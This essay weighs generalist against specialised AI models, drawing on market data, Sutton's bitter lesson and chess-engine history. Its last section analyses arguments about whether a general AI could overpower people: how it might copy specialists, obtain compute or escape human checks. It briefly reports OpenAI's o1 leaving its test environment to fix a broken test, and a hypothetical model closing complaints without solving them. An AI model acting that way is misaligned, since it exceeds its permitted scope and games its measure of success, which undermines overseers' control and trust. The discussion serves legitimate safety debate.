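Ramp, a company that handles business payments, tracks what its American customers spend on AI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that frontier models such as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol produced 53% of tokens at their peak in August 2026, but 45% by early September. Some companies had made a cheaper model the default for all employees. The average price of a million tokens had fallen 41% since March, from $1.15 to 68 cents. Ramp's chief economist told Fortune (2026) that this was a "crack in the AI thesis", because customers were starting to treat tokens as a commodity.

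This was a contest between larger and smaller models. The cheaper models that gained users, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude's Sonnet series, are generalists too. Big Technology also cites Meta's personal agent Muse, which works well without a frontier model. Meta's Muse Spark costs $4.25 per million output tokens and OpenAI's most advanced model, GPT-6 Astra, costs $50, but Muse Spark is no more specialised than Astra.

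Big Technology describes the fall from 53% to 45% as a shift in dollars, but Ramp's report measures it in tokens. The difference matters because frontier tokens cost more. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) puts the frontier models' share of spending at 67.7% in September and 69.5% in October. A 45% share of tokens and a 67.7% share of spending imply that frontier tokens cost about two and a half times as much as other tokens on average, although the two reports may not count exactly the same models. Businesses were using smaller generalists for more of their work but still spent most of their money on large ones.

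The shift to cheaper models is only one reason revenue has grown slowly. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* attributes two months of almost no growth in token spending mainly to falling prices for the frontier models themselves.

Developers who can easily switch models seem more willing to accept weaker performance for a lower price. *model release exhaustion*, a post on an investor's blog, examines OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. In one week of August, six models handled 80% of its tokens. They had about 77% of the performance of frontier models and cost 50 cents per million tokens, against $20 for Fable 5.

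One product closer to a specialist has also spread quickly. Ramp's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* reports that Jev, which TypeSafe AI designed for specific business uses, gained one percentage point of market adoption within a month. That figure counts customers and doesn't measure how much work they moved to Jev.

### What the winning fields have in common

General models produced better-quality results than specialised ones on tasks that use abilities many other tasks also need. For example, answering a question about a company's accounts requires language, arithmetic and multi-step reasoning, which a model can learn from material on other subjects. Training on the knowledge described as overhead in premise 3 was often useful.

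Specialised models have kept their lead on data unlike ordinary text, such as the positions of atoms or the air pressure at thousands of points. They also need plenty of records and a clear measure of success. Within those fields, broader training has often helped, as it did for AlphaFold 3. A specialised model can also outperform a general one when it is trained on data from one object, such as an electrical transformer whose owner has years of measurements.

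These boundaries can move quickly. On exchange rates, TimesFM 2.0 scored 12.374 (lower is better), the worst of the seven models that Soni and colleagues tested. TimesFM 2.5, which has fewer than half as many weights, scored 2.167, the best of the seven.

The kind of task matters more to the cost comparison than the field does. Classifying headlines and forecasting thousands of similar series are narrow, repetitive tasks with enough past examples to learn from, and very small models do them well. Premise 3 largely holds for such tasks, because a general model uses far more computing than they require.

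None of these comparisons gave both models the same data and computing power. The one between BloombergGPT and BLOOM came closest, and BloombergGPT, the specialised model, did better, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect. GPT-4 then outperformed BloombergGPT on most of the same tasks because OpenAI could spend much more on a model that customers in every industry would use.

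## Does the bitter lesson contradict the history of chips?

General models have overtaken many specialised ones at mathematics and programming, and AI researchers often explain such results with Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who later won the Turing Award, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His lesson appears to contradict the history of chips, because it favours generality in AI research, while chip designs have become more specialised since about 2005.

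### What Sutton claimed

A general method is a way of building systems that works in many fields. Sutton recommends general methods that keep improving with more computation, and he names two, search and learning. The alternative is to build human knowledge of a field, such as the principles of good chess, into the program. He argues that this always helps at first, but that progress then levels off and the program is overtaken by one that has less built-in knowledge and uses more computation.

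His explanation is that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially, while most researchers have worked as if the amount available to them would stay the same. They could combine both approaches, but time spent on one is lost to the other, and hand-written knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

Sutton gives four examples:

| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
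|---|---|---|
| Chess | human understanding of the game | deep search, by 1997 |
| Go | human understanding, to reduce the need for search | search, with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | statistical models from the 1970s, then deep learning |
| Computer vision | edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | deep neural networks |

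Sutton's claim is about the methods that make the best use of computation. He doesn't claim that one network should do every task, but many readers took a cruder message from his essay. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces the slogan "Scale Is All You Need" to the essay and rejects the slogan, arguing that scale is necessary but not sufficient.

### Deep Blue's chess chips

Sutton's chess example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue searched through its possible moves, its opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each sequence and chose the move that led to the best score against the strongest replies. This kind of search is a general method because it works for many games.

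Deep Blue's hardware was extremely specialised. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes 480 custom chips, each with an eight-by-eight array of circuits that served as a chessboard and worked out all the possible moves in parallel. In a search 12 moves deep, counting both players' moves, one ordinary computer searched the first four, thirty computers searched the next four, and the chess chips searched the last four.

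Each of IBM's chess chips examined at least 2 million positions a second on about one watt. A universal processor would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to examine one position, so each chip matched a processor running about 100 billion instructions a second. The chips gave IBM an amount of computation in 1997 that universal chips could supply at a similar cost only years later. A general method therefore worked well on a very specialised chip.

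Michael Nielsen, a scientist who calls himself an outsider to the field, objects that Deep Blue also contained a lot of human knowledge. It judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on experts' analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. For example, a rook is worth more on a column that no pawn blocks. Deep Blue gave the rook about half of that bonus if the blocking pawn might be able to capture an enemy pawn, because the capture would move the blocking pawn off the column. That rule was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

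Hsu's account supports Nielsen. Their first match, in 1996, was tied after four games, but Kasparov had by then identified Deep Blue's weaknesses, and he won the last two. The team therefore designed the next chip to hold as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible, and made speed the second priority. In early tests, a hardware bug slowed a single chip to about the search speed of the best commercial program on a PC. The chip still won all ten games against two leading commercial programs, which speed can't explain. Hsu cautions that those programs had serious weaknesses, which the chess chips exploited repeatedly.

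### One method, three networks

Twenty years after Deep Blue, Google DeepMind built a chess player without human strategy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of a game and a network of random weights. For any position, the network estimates the final result and gives each possible move a probability. AlphaZero uses these estimates to guide a search, plays the moves that the search prefers, and finishes a game against itself. A training program then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

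loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1, 0 or −1) and v is the result the network predicted. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.64. πₐ is the share of the search spent on move a, and pₐ is the probability the network had given that move. The last term discourages very large weights θ. Training improves the network's predictions of both the winner and the outcome of its own search, so the next search starts from better estimates.

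The formula contains nothing specific to chess, and DeepMind used the same method for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero passed the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo in under two, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol after eight. These times are a little misleading because 5,000 TPUs were generating the practice games.

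However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network couldn't play Go, so the general method had produced three specialists. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel raised a similar point made by the philosopher Toby Ord, who had described MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, as a general framework for training specialised intelligences. Sutton replied that the idea behind MuZero was completely general and that its developers had not set out to make one agent for all the games.

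A later version of Stockfish was a specialist too. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (Breunig, 2025) compares it with Leela, which learnt chess from the rules alone by playing an enormous number of games. Stockfish's developers used Leela's learning techniques to train a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's, and added it to their own very efficient search. Stockfish then overtook Leela, and it can run on a phone.

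Breunig presents this as a limit to the bitter lesson, because the winner used a smaller network and more human engineering. The result counts against the slogan about scale. But Stockfish improved by replacing human judgements about positions with learnt ones, as Sutton would have recommended, and it still depends on search. The example is better evidence that a narrow system can make good use of general methods.

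Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialised AI but accept the bitter lesson, because they distinguish between building knowledge of a field into a system and specialising the system in that field. For example, AlphaZero's chess network specialised completely in chess without any human advice on strategy.

### The missing premise

A company could follow Sutton's advice by training a thousand narrow networks with one learning method. To conclude that a single generalist would do better, we must also assume that training on some tasks improves performance on others, which researchers call transfer, and that this improvement outweighs any interference between the tasks.

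One reasonable argument for extending the lesson in this way is that restricting a network to financial documents relies on a person's judgement about which material will help. With enough computation, a network trained on everything might find useful connections that this person would have missed. AlphaFold 3's improvement from a wider range of molecules fits that argument. But games of Go had no obvious use for the chess network, and learning them would have taken up some of its training.

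Sutton himself doesn't accept the premise for today's systems. "We're not seeing transfer anywhere", he told Patel. He argued that the usual training procedure solves the problems a network has seen but doesn't favour solutions that also work elsewhere. When a network does generalise well, he credited researchers who tried different designs until one worked. He cited catastrophic forgetting as an example of bad generalisation.

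Patel countered that language models had progressed from simple sums to olympiad mathematics, which requires many different techniques. Sutton answered that nobody knows exactly what these models have already seen. He added that if a problem has only one solution, finding it doesn't count as generalisation.

Sutton is applying a stricter standard than a business would. A company that wants its letters sorted doesn't care whether the transfer came from the algorithm or from a researcher's patient work. But his doubt about the evidence is fair, because general models usually have more data and computation than the specialised models they beat. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised models for structured data, finds that both sides have relied mostly on assertion and isolated demonstrations. It describes Sutton's argument as historical and calls for controlled experiments,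 which nobody has yet carried out.

### Specialised chips and general methods

The method, the finished system and the hardware can each be general or specialised:

| System | Method | What the finished system does | Main hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | general search, with much chess knowledge | chess | custom chess chips |
| AlphaZero | general search and learning | one game per network | TPUs |
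| Stockfish today | search and learning, with much engineering for chess | chess | ordinary CPUs |
| Large language model | general learning | many unrelated tasks | GPUs and TPUs |

The most general system in the table runs on specialised chips, while Stockfish, which only plays chess, runs well on universal ones. TPUs were part of DeepMind's success from early on. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a version of AlphaGo used four of them in a 60-game online tournament against leading professionals. The tournament was preparation for AlphaGo's May 2017 match against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, which AlphaGo won 3–0.

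The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary techniques by 1989, but CPUs of that time performed multiplications largely one after another, which made networks with many layers impractical until GPUs removed that obstacle.

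Writing in Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind compare two projects from 2012. Google's DistBelief trained networks on tens of thousands of CPU cores, while AlexNet needed only two GPUs. The gap is very large, although the comparison isn't exact because the networks were different.

This history complicates Sutton's account, which is based on the falling cost of computation in general. Neural networks benefited most when one kind of computation, matrix multiplication, became cheap. Methods that need other operations gained less. For example, capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

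A supporter of the bitter lesson could reply that deep learning won fairly because it made the best use of more computation. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg worry that this is hard to test. People design chips for successful methods, and those chips make the same methods even more successful. A new idea that doesn't rely on matrix multiplication may never get a fair test.

They recommend adding flexibility to chips that have already succeeded, as Nvidia did when it made its graphics chips programmable. They consider a chip already too specialised if it can't run new approaches as they appear.

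A week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in *A Better Lesson* that special chips for trained networks would be tied to one network structure, so every new problem would require new hardware. Taalas has since built a chip like that, but most AI chips, such as the TPU, can run nearly any network.

### When computation stops getting cheaper

The histories of chips and of AI research both depend on how quickly the general option improves. Thompson and Spanuth measured this rate, λ, for universal chips. Sutton similarly writes that if the available computation stayed constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance.

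A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not part of Sutton's essay, shows the similarity. Suppose that hand-written knowledge is worth K times as much computation, and that the computation available to researchers grows continuously at rate r. The general method draws level after

t = ln K / r

This is the same formula as for the time a general product needs to catch up with a specialised one.

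| Yearly growth in computation | Knowledge worth 10 times the computation | Knowledge worth 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 48%, universal chips per dollar, 2000–2004 | 6 years | 18 years |
| 8%, universal chips per dollar, 2008–2013 | 30 years | 90 years |
| 2.9-fold, the largest AI training runs | 2 years | 7 years |

The last row assumes that spending on the largest runs doubles each year, roughly as it has since GPT-4, and that computing becomes 30% cheaper. At 48% or more, researchers who rely on a tenfold advantage from expert knowledge will probably lose it during their careers, but at 8% they could retire before that happens. Slower progress therefore makes built-in knowledge more attractive to a researcher, just as it makes a specialised chip more attractive to a buyer.

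Nielsen complains that "ultimately" in Sutton's claim gives no guidance, since it could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses, without claiming evidence, that a system like AlphaZero, if built in 1997, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. The formula has the same weakness without an estimate of K, which nobody has measured for most fields. Some human knowledge may also keep gaining value. Nielsen points out that better mathematics has sped up the factoring of large whole numbers more than faster chips have.

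Both Nielsen and Brooks expected the bitter lesson to weaken as progress in chips slowed. Brooks added that large networks would use too much power to be practical in small robots. He noted that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. Nielsen was less pessimistic and thought computation per dollar might still improve a millionfold or more over the next few decades, partly through better TPUs and similar chips. If the cost of computation fell by 30% a year, a millionfold improvement would take about 39 years.

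Specialised chips have therefore helped keep the bitter lesson true, because they kept making computation cheaper for general learning methods after progress in universal chips slowed.

Higher spending did even more. In February 2026, an economist writing for Econlib attributed much of AI's progress to an extraordinary mobilisation of money and compared that mobilisation to the Manhattan Project. Spending can't grow at the recent rate for long, because ten more years of annual doubling would raise the cost of the largest training run from hundreds of millions of dollars to hundreds of billions. If spending levelled off, the general method would need about 6 years instead of 2 to overcome a tenfold advantage, even if computing kept getting 30% cheaper each year.

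### Where the human knowledge went

Brooks also disputes that successful systems contain so little human knowledge. Designers of convolutional networks, the kind behind many advances in computer vision, build in the knowledge that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. They do this by having the network apply the same small set of weights at every position. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 3 by 3 set has nine weights, while separate connections from every pixel to every point in a next layer of the same size would require about 2.5 billion.

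Sutton accepts convolution as one of the few built-in ideas that survived, so the disagreement is partly about how much built-in knowledge is too much. Brooks also argues that people have moved their effort to designing the network, choosing the training procedure and labelling the examples, and he wants all of this counted in the cost. The Econlib article reaches a similar conclusion about today's language models, since people guide the training by rating the models' answers.

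Breunig adds that someone has to decide what counts as success. Success is easy to define in chess, where a program must win, and in transcription, where the text must match the spoken words. The business scholar Ethan Mollick had suggested that any organisation able to define quality and supply enough examples could train AI agents on results alone, without understanding its own procedures. Breunig doubts that most organisations can define quality. An insurer can check whether a model put a letter in the right category, but measuring how well it treated an angry customer is harder. If the insurer rewarded a model for closing complaints quickly, the model might learn to close them without solving the customers' problems.

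This difficulty affects both specialists and generalists, though a narrow task often has a clearer goal. Breunig's example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with only 27 million weights. Its developer, Sapient, trained it on about 1,000 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, and reported a score of 40.3%, higher than some large generalists of the time. Breunig noted that nobody had yet verified the result. Generalists now score much higher, and their cost per puzzle has fallen. OpenAI reportedly spent about $30,000 per puzzle on its first high score, in December 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52 cents per puzzle.

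### Do language models follow the lesson?

Many developers cite Sutton to justify ever larger language models, but he was much less sure in his conversation with Patel. He agreed that these models use massive computation, but said they also absorb huge amounts of human knowledge from text, which is in limited supply. He expects systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson.

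Patel proposed a compromise in which AI starts with a language model and then learns from experience. Sutton replied that researchers could have started with human knowledge in every earlier case too, and that doing so had always turned out badly because they became attached to that knowledge. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel said Sutton had made valid criticisms but maintained that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other.

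The history of Go programs supports Sutton, since AlphaGo learnt partly from human games and AlphaZero surpassed it without them. Recent progress in mathematics and programming favours Patel, because models such as OpenAI's o3 learnt first from human text and then improved greatly through reinforcement learning. But programs can check answers in these fields, and Sutton regards mathematics as a special case. He thinks knowledge of the physical world has to come from experience.

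Sutton's alternative might produce more specialists than today's language models do. He argues that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, so it has to learn about its clients and colleagues while it works. Two copies of the same agent in different companies would acquire different knowledge. Sutton hopes that digital agents could share what they learn, but he warns that knowledge absorbed from one agent could corrupt another. He also told Patel that the bitter lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and might not apply to the next.

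## What does this change in the argument about AI power?

Some people who doubt that a general AI could become dangerously powerful reason in three steps:

1. A specialised AI does each task better than a general one.
2. People can own the specialised systems and decide what they do.
3. A general AI would therefore have no decisive advantage over people equipped with those systems.

The contests between models already count against step 1 as a general rule. The other two steps depend on who can obtain the specialised models. Two works come close to making this argument, and neither bases it on chips.

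### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to be a growing collection of services rather than one agent that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Each service would have a bounded task, such as translation, engineering design or medical research, and one service would develop new ones. The collection could then do anything a single general agent could, so customers would have little reason to build the agent.

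He bases his case for specialisation on the division of labour. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers who learned their fields separately, because most of what each knows is of little use to the others. He discusses hardware mainly to compare it with the brain, and estimates that a $150,000 machine from 2017 probably exceeded the brain's raw computing capacity.

Drexler's argument doesn't require narrow training either. His translation service could draw on psychology, history and chemistry, as long as it only translates. A large language model that only translates would count as such a service, so evidence that broad training improves a model does little to weaken his argument.

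He also does not conclude that people would be safe. He warns that AI services could help bad actors or be used to build dangerous agents, and he thinks someone will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it.

### Barak and Edelman's two firms

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman divide AI systems by how far ahead they plan. A system with short-term goals designs a bridge or writes a program, and people can judge the result on its own merits. A system with long-term goals might run a company for a decade. Taking over the world would require long-term goals.

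They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and one run entirely by AI. They argue that the AI-run firm would gain little from its cleverer strategist because the distant future is too unpredictable. Sophisticated weather models are much better than simple ones at forecasting a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer.

They also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 above it, yet earned three times as much as the doctors. If quick reasoning determined how good people were at long-term strategy, companies would presumably choose leaders with higher scores.

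The same data partly support the opposite conclusion, because chief executives of the smallest companies scored only 0.4 above average and scores rose with company size. Differences between people are also weak evidence about a planner that can run thousands of copies of itself. A reader commenting on the essay objects that science needs long-term plans too. Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry, long before Perelman turned the outline into a proof.

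Another argument is that a system rewarded only at the end of a long task rarely gets a reward during training. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, 37% of attempts at a 100-step task succeed, but only about 0.004% of attempts at a 1,000-step task. Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Its later successes with language models came mainly in mathematics and programming, which fits their expectation that AI will be strongest at work people can evaluate quickly.

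Their distinction is between short-term and long-term goals, and both general and specialised systems can have either kind. For example, a general language model that writes one program at a time has short-term goals, and a narrow system that manages a pension fund for decades has long-term ones.

### Who would hold the specialists?

*Reframing Superintelligence* appeared just before developers began routinely adapting one large language model to many jobs. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services"), written more than four years later, argues that this practice changes the outlook considerably. In its hypothetical example, automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion. A developer could instead spend $999 billion on a general model and another $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs the same either way, but ten cost $10 trillion from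 scratch and just over $1 trillion with a shared model.

Only a few companies could afford the general model, and most specialised models would be modified versions of it. An insurer might pay for its own adapter to sort letters and still depend on the company that holds the base model. If that company keeps the base model's weights private, it can raise the price or withdraw the model, but an insurer with its own copy of the weights can keep using them on any suitable processor.

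Flaws in the base model could also spread to specialists throughout the economy. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* suggests that the small number of developers partly offsets this risk, because a concentrated industry is easier to control. It probably exaggerates the concentration when it predicts that a developer training with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have almost no market share. Smaller generalists have been gaining users this year, and anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.1 8B or DeepSeek's R1. At the frontier, though, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies defining the course of AI.

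Even if people didn't trust the best general model, they could distill useful specialists from it. Barak and Edelman similarly propose extracting powerful short-term modules from systems with long-term goals. But a specialist might also learn some of the general model's faults, so people would have to test it.

### When both sides have the same tools

Suppose a specialised AI scores 90 on an engineering task and a general AI scores 60. People who use the specialised AI do better than the general AI working alone. But if the general AI can send its designs to the same specialised AI, both sides score 90 and people lose their 30-point lead. Better specialised AIs therefore protect people only if people can stop the general AI from using them.

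A general AI could use a specialised AI as a paid service, run a copy of the specialised AI's weights, or train a new one. Each option requires something that people may be able to withhold, such as an account, the weights, suitable data or enough processors. The general AI may already have all of these if its owner has asked it to develop software or other models. Drexler's collection of services includes some for building AI, so a general agent with access could use those too.

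Defenders benefit from cheap copying in the same way. Once one organisation has a model that finds and repairs flaws in software, thousands of others can run it without paying for its development. Barak and Edelman expect short-term AI to help people write much more software with a mathematical proof of its security. Such a proof covers only the properties that its writers specified, but it protects against human criminals as well as AI.

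Drexler distinguishes supercapabilities from superpowers. A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by today's standards. A superpower, a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a particular superpower at a time. If many people have equally good systems for planning or security, a general AI with such a system has no superpower in that area.

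This equality wouldn't arise by itself. In Drexler's proposal, people would use advanced AI early to simulate attacks and design defences, with the simulations biased in the attackers' favour. They would then put well-resourced defences in place, watch for dangerous physical preparations and stop them. The plan assumes that people have enough time to prepare before a hostile general agent appears. A hospital may also have nobody to install an excellent security model, even if it is entitled to a free copy.

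### Branwen's case for agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against the idea that people will stay in charge of the specialised AIs they own. A tool AI only gives information or advice. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. An agent AI acts on its own conclusions. Branwen argues that agents will win out over tools for two reasons.

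The first is speed. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the AI's work and one for a person to check it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, its share falls to about five minutes, but the job still takes over an hour, so it is only about nine times faster than before. Without the check, it would be 111 times faster. The owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI gets faster.

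The second reason is that acting improves thinking. A system that can choose which data to study, when to calculate for longer and which outside software to use should learn more from the same resources. Branwen also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always give advice instead of acting. This assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also leaves out the harm a disastrous action could do, though Branwen accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents.

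Branwen cites chess as a precedent. Teams of people and programs once beat programs playing alone, but by about 2007 the teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes. Barak and Edelman agree that human partners eventually became unnecessary in chess, but they doubt that running a company resembles chess, where the rules are fixed and a program can replay any position.

None of this favours generalists over specialists. Branwen's examples include a high-frequency trading algorithm, which is extremely narrow and acts without waiting for a person. Barak and Edelman count self-driving cars and trading programs as short-term AI. Branwen's argument is a problem for step 2 because competition may push people to direct their specialist systems less and less, even if they still own them.

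Drexler replies that speed matters most for tactical decisions, but that a strategy's quality matters more than how fast someone chooses it. People could set the policy and let AI carry it out. In the ten-hour job, checking only one result in ten would raise the average speed-up from 9 to about 53, but how much control people keep would then depend on how well they choose which results to check.

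### Computing, competition and delegation

A general AI that copied every specialist would still need processors to run them. If defenders had 10,000 processors and the AI had 100, the defenders could run a hundred times as many copies of the same model. Barak and Edelman add that if progress comes mainly from more computation, an AI can't improve without limit by rewriting its own software. This reply is strongest against an AI that has to obtain computing power without permission. A model running in its developer's data centres already has a lot of computing power, and to cut it off the developer would have to notice a problem and be willing to shut down a profitable service.

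Drexler also expects there to be many systems of similar ability, which could check each other's work and compete. The benefit depends on how different they are. If three systems each miss a dangerous plan 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time, but this could rise to 10% if they share a base model and the same blind spot. Drexler therefore regards diversity as essential, and concedes that rapid progress with private tools could concentrate the strongest capabilities in one organisation.

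Delegation also has drawbacks. A general AI that relies on other people's specialists has to describe each job, supply the information and check the result. Every request also gives the specialist's owner a chance to notice something suspicious and refuse. People face the same work when they delegate, but as Barak and Edelman point out, checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A proof that took years to discover may take an afternoon to verify. These drawbacks matter less for a general AI that runs its own copies of the specialists or has learned their skills. It could also write instructions and read results much faster than a person.

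### Positions since 2025

In June 2025, Drexler extended his view in his online essay series, *AI Prospects*, writing that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role", because some systems would specialise in coordinating the others. Two years into the series, *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes AI as "a resource, not a thing" and reports that systems with many components have become dominant. Microsoft's security system MDASH fits that description. But dividing the work among many models doesn't necessarily divide the power, because whoever controls the coordinating model can decide which specialists to use and for what.

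A summary posted beneath *How and why to read Drexler on AI* identifies similar questions that Drexler leaves underexplored, including how economic power will be concentrated and when people might still want agents.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about the dangers of AI, rejects the idea that developers can choose to build obedient tools. It argues that training a model to be more effective also tends to make it more driven, and that companies want agents because customers do. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which left its test environment to fix a broken test. That is evidence of initiative on a single task, which a model can show without having plans that last for years. But it suggests that owning a model doesn't guarantee control over how it does its job.

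### What the comparison with chips contributes

The comparison mainly supports step 1, but it also makes the other two steps look stronger than they are. A general AI with the right access can copy a specialised model or train one. If specialised models were as hard to copy as specialised chips, the owners of the best ones could deny them to a general AI.

Drexler's points about the division of labour and superpowers don't depend on the comparison with chips. Neither do Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-term planning or Branwen's argument about slow human checks. The case for controlling computing power depends only on the supply of chips, not on whether specialised chips beat universal ones.
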